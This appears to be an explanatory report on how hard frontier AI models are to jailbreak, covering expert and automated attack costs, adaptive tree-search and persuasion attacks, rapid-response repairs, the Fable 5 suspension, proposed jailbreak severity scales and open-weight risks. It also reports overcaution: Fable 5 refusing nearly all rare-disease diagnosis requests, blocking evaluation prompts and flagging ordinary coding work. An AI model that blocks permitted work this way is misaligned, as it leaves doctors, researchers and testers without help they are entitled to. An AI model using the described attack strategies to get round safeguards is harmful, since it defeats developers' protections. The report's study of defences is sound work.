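UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in about 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. UK AISI credits better safety training, real-time monitoring, and more effort by companies to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Part of the 40-fold gain therefore came from updating defences rather than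 from better training.

The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, and seven hours, the time needed to invent the jailbreak, is only about a working day. A novice would probably need far longer, but someone who gets the jailbreak from its inventor avoids most of that work.

The gain also applies mainly to biology. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, but UK AISI found that jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request are often much easier to find, even on the same model. Some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. Developers have built classifiers that cover only biological weapons. Requests about these weapons also have relatively few innocent uses, so developers can block them broadly without annoying many people. Cybersecurity requests are harder to block because defenders ask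 many of the same questions as attackers.

Anthropic ran a public challenge on an early version of its classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's 2025 safeguards report, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed 50 hours on average, and none needed less than about 33. Even after a jailbreak had worked on seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours, so "universal" jailbreaks aren't always ready to use on a new request.

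The jailbreaks also made the answers worse. Anthropic graded answers by how many useful details they contained. Across the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8, compared with 7.0 for a version of the model without safeguards. The gap was partly because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score. The company warns that its deployed classifiers may be easier to get past than those in the challenge because they are smaller and aim for fewer false positives.

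### What a jailbreak costs to find

Expert hours are hard to compare between laboratories because experts differ. FAR.AI, an American non-profit, instead ran the same automated attacks on four leading models in July 2026 and estimated what an attacker would have to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started from 67 building blocks, which they call primitives, as Dabas and colleagues do. They adapted most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. The primitives can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

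The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
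|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, reports a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity alone. This is the cost of running FAR.AI's own tools, not a market price.

The researchers deliberately adapted public prompts instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks. They relied on the underlying mechanism still working in a new form. Attackers who learn across campaigns do the same when they keep a strategy and discard its wording. This approach worked very well against the two weaker models. Expertise also helped, since 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random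 ones. The experts mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had found, but did so more reliably.

A newer version was not always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are impressive, but they don't show that no attack works. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss every one about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably below 0.3%. But just under 0.3% of 100 million combinations could still be nearly 300,000 working attacks. Timm and colleagues also left out every attack that adjusts to the model's answers, and those attacks tend to work best.

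Other testers did break GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card of 9 July 2026 for the model, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch. The testers developed some of them within hours, although they had extensive inside information that an ordinary user would lack. Any repairs OpenAI made between rounds therefore didn't stop the testers from finding more jailbreaks. A model can pass FAR.AI's test and still be broken by skilled people with time to study it, as FAR.AI warns.

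The results still show that some developers can stop the cheap attacks. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on this kind of problem for a decade, was until recently fairly pessimistic about building effective defences, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

### When the attacker adapts

Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models against attackers, including some that adapt, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. He used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from hate speech to copyright, a much wider range than the weapons and cyber requests in FAR.AI's test. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

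One attack was a tree search, in which an attacking model writes several prompts, drops the ones that do badly and reworks the rest. In another, the attacking model rewrote the request once, using ordinary persuasion, and got no feedback. The last kind applied fixed disguises to the request. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
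| Tree search, counting only attempts that got an answer | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got an answer | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fixed disguises hardly worked, which fits the idea that developers have closed the gaps they know about. Tree search did much better and usually succeeded within the first step or two. Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against tree search came from returning no text. Fable 5 returned text in only 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 did answer, tree search broke it almost as often as it broke Opus 4.8.

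More surprisingly, the next version, Fable 5.1, had an attack success rate of 8.2% over the two attacks that all three models faced, three times Fable 5's 2.7% and higher than Opus 4.8's 5.8%. It improved in one important area, child safety, where tree search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. But persuasion, the cheapest attack that worked, went from almost useless to nearly as effective as tree search.

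Franco added Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model, so part of the rise may be due to a better attacker. He considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size. A stronger attacker wouldn't explain why child safety improved. The tests also didn't reproduce a full commercial service with its monitoring and account bans, and they counted single answers to any of thousands of requests instead of universal jailbreaks. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that each release is harder to break than the last. In the queueing calculation, a new release stops the old strategies from working, but Fable 5.1 may have allowed some to work again.

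### Rapid response as a procedure

Anthropic set out how it would repair a broken safeguard in its 2025 safeguards report, before most of these models existed. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone notices the jailbreak, through offline monitoring, an outsider's report or a hired firm's searches.
2. Staff judge how urgent it is. They consider whether the jailbreak is public, how many requests it works on, how good the answers are, what each possible fix would cost, and how much the fix would get in honest users' way.
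3. If an adjustment to the classifiers will do, staff train a new version, test it and send it out. If the jailbreak exposes a more basic weakness, they design a new defence.
4. Monitoring continues, to see whether the fix holds.

The second step adds to the response time, because a classifier that blocks the attack may also block thousands of legitimate requests, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

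Anthropic offered outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 per universal jailbreak, depending on quality. Someone who earned the top reward with 50 hours of work would make $520 an hour. The company also planned to run its monitors on the systems that people seeking the rewards attack. This is a good way to test detection, because Anthropic learns from the reports which attacks succeeded and can check whether the monitors caught them.

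As evidence that the procedure works, Anthropic reports that it had an effective fix for each of the few potentially serious jailbreaks that testers found before launch, and that it could quickly fix "many" jailbreaks in its own tests. Peng and colleagues' laboratory results make this believable. But Anthropic already knew about each of these jailbreaks, so this evidence doesn't show how quickly it would notice a new one.

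Government testers have also helped check the procedure. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave them prototypes of its safeguards before release, so that they could attack a defence while it was still easy to change. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce.

### The Fable 5 case

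Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The safety of Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on its safeguards. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards.

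| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

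The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for all of them.

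Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government, Amazon and others, and trained a classifier to block the behaviour the researchers had described. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Peng and colleagues found that even good repairs work less well on altered versions of an attack. An attacker who had learned the strategy behind this technique would try altered versions first.

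### Engineering time and negotiation time

The controls lasted 18 days, but that isn't a measure of how long Anthropic needed to repair a classifier. By the company's figures, training and evaluating one takes a few hours, though getting it to users can take days. Anthropic didn't publish the date on which the new classifier was ready, so the engineering could have taken anything from a few days to most of the 18.

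The rest of the time went to finding out what the problem was and agreeing on a solution. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and the evidence until then had been verbal. The company was working from a report it believed, but had not confirmed, was the basis for the order. Developers and governments also had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was, or when a repair was good enough to end the restrictions. Both sides might complete these steps faster next time, but better classifiers wouldn't speed them up.

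Fable 5 was available for only about three days before it was suspended, so attackers could not use the jailbreak for the full 18 days. Suspending a model is the fastest response, but it blocks every legitimate request along with every attack. If attackers found one new strategy a month and a suspension always followed within three days, they would have a working strategy about 10% of the time, compared with 45% if each strategy worked for 18 days. But if each repair also took 18 days, the model would be unavailable for more than half of every month.

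The detection was quick and partly lucky. Researchers at a company with good reason to report the problem found it within days of the release, if not before. The procedure worked as its designers had hoped, in that well-meaning people found the problem early. But we can infer little from this case about how long Anthropic would take to notice a bypass that a criminal found first.

### How serious was it?

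The US government considered the bypass serious enough to restrict a product with hundreds of millions of users, and cited its national security powers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The government's reasoning is hard to judge fairly because it is known mainly from Anthropic's accounts.

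Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. In the company's tests, several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to find a universal jailbreak, and none had succeeded. Anthropic argued that government recalls over narrow jailbreaks like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

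The company also said that the bypass had reached only into the classifiers' safety margin, where requests are probably harmless, so an attacker would gain little. If that is right, the wide margin worked as intended, because the jailbreak did not reach the more dangerous requests beyond it.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Its account is detailed and plausible, and others could check it because it names the models that could do the same thing. But Anthropic is not a neutral source, since the government had just shut down its main product.

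Anthropic arguably had reason to show more concern. An attacker who learns across campaigns might develop a narrow bypass into a broader one, so a harmless first result is weak reassurance, especially when the model is so capable without its safeguards. However, testers kept looking, and at the end of June Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI also found none in mid-July, though it used a more limited set of attacks.

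### The cost to honest users

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this and promised to reduce it, but didn't say how large the increase was.

Fable 5's safeguards were already strict at launch. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model before the suspension, because it refused some test prompts or sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8. It sent every ProgramBench prompt to Opus 4.8. Testers sometimes couldn't tell which model they were measuring.

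The separate biology safeguards were stricter still. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), researchers asked the model to diagnose rare diseases, and it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases (99.4%). Anthropic had announced that blocked requests would go to Opus 4.8, but none of the 1,945 requests refused in these tests, which were run through the API, did. The researchers usually did not get even a partial answer, though on another medical test, 39 of the 305 refused answers already contained substantial clinical reasoning when the safeguards stopped them.

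Anthropic had reason to be cautious because its own assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon help they couldn't get elsewhere. Disease research can also require the same dangerous substances as a weapon. But a doctor trying to identify a rare disease is a clear example of a harmless user. The company later redesigned one of its biology classifiers, so a defence that is updated can also correct its false positives. That careful redesign took several weeks, while the emergency repair in June took less than three. A developer under pressure may find it easier to block more requests now and restore honest users' access later.

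### Rating jailbreaks

Software companies have rated security flaws for about two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. No such scale existed for jailbreaks in June 2026, which made the dispute over Fable 5 harder to settle. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The draft applies to cybersecurity and rates a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions:

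- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak informational. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

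The second question separates narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days as a universal jailbreak, which people could add to almost any request. A technique that works on only one software flaw would score zero for breadth.

A jailbreak's rating can fall over time because the first question compares it with existing tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when nothing else could, would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that lets a model do the same thing today is rated zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

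According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything the Fable 5 bypass unlocked. The bypass would therefore score zero on the first question, and the rest of the scale wouldn't matter. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic wrote it during a dispute over a jailbreak, and it supports Anthropic's side. It also depends on someone testing the alternatives honestly, and the developer usually has the easiest access to the evidence.

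The scale is less suited to attackers who learn across campaigns. It rates a technique as reported, but much of the danger may lie in what an attacker can turn it into. A jailbreak known to only one attacker would also score low for availability, even though its secrecy keeps it working. Assessors can correct for this by raising the rating if they know that an attacker has the jailbreak, but they usually won't know.

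Ratings are useful mainly if they change how quickly people act. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying a preliminary defence as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and is setting up a team to watch for reports 24 hours a day. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS and two newer systems. One estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and the other helps an organisation decide how soon to act. Software defenders came to need all three kinds of judgement, because a severe flaw that nobody exploits may be less urgent than a moderate one that thousands of people exploit.

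In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, proposed its own rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by the capability they give, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match the first three questions in Anthropic's draft. An industry-wide scale improves on one company's, but the companies still wrote the scale they will be judged by.

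Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish their findings once they and the company agree on timing, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* supports the channel but notes that it pays nothing and doesn't cover chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It suggests that cyber jailbreaks got an open channel more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk. Being able to tell other developers is valuable because an attacker who learns across campaigns will take a strategy that one company has blocked and try it on another company's model.

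### What testers have found since

Several later findings suggest that leading models still have weaknesses, although outsiders can rarely tell which ones a developer has fixed. 0DIN says it has other jailbreaks of Fable 5, but this is unverified. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 are better evidence because he describes his method and reports his counts, but they cover single harmful answers that vary widely in severity.

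The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures. It is published by Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, and measures the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one of 50 attempts to get help with chemical weapons would succeed about half the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker who made all 50 attempts from one account would give the developer's monitors 50 chances to notice.

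### Why nobody can repair open weights

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5, add a classifier and bring it back because every user reached the model through the company's own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. During those 11 days, Moonshot could have repaired the model for every user. It can still publish a better version, but it can't change or recall the copies people already have.

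People who run their own copy of a model can switch off any classifier that comes with it, and their conversations go unmonitored. The only safeguard left is the model's safety training, and UK AISI notes that basic techniques can remove it cheaply. Kimi K3 resisted a learning attacker fairly well in the tests of Self-Evolving Defense, but someone who has the weights can remove its refusals with a little more training instead of finding ways around them. FAR.AI's *Model Evaluation* page advises companies and governments to treat the release of any model that users can train further as the release of its "evil twin", which has the same abilities and will use them for any purpose.

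An open model is the extreme case in the queueing calculation. A strategy that works on it never stops working, so L has no limit, and the chance that attackers have at least one working strategy can only rise. A new release doesn't reset the count of working strategies, because the developer can't withdraw the old model as it could a hosted one. Attackers can also practise on the open model in private for as long as they like and then try what they have learned on hosted models.

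Open models tend to be weaker against ordinary jailbreaks too. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models for Cisco and found serious weaknesses in all of them. In 2026, GLM-5.2 ranked fourth of 31 models for capability but 24th for security, according to F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not*. F5 sells security products, but its ranking agrees with the government tests, in which experts broke open models very quickly.

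A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has to solve the problem before release. One possibility is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model never learned. UK AISI reports early evidence that this can remove harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, although it isn't yet clear how precise or effective the method is.

Open models also limit what good safeguards on hosted models can achieve. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind hosted ones, and F5 cites an average gap of about four months for the first half of 2026. Even if a developer perfectly guards a dangerous ability in a hosted model, an open model may offer the same ability within a year. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare, for instance by fixing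 the software flaws that the next open model will be able to find.
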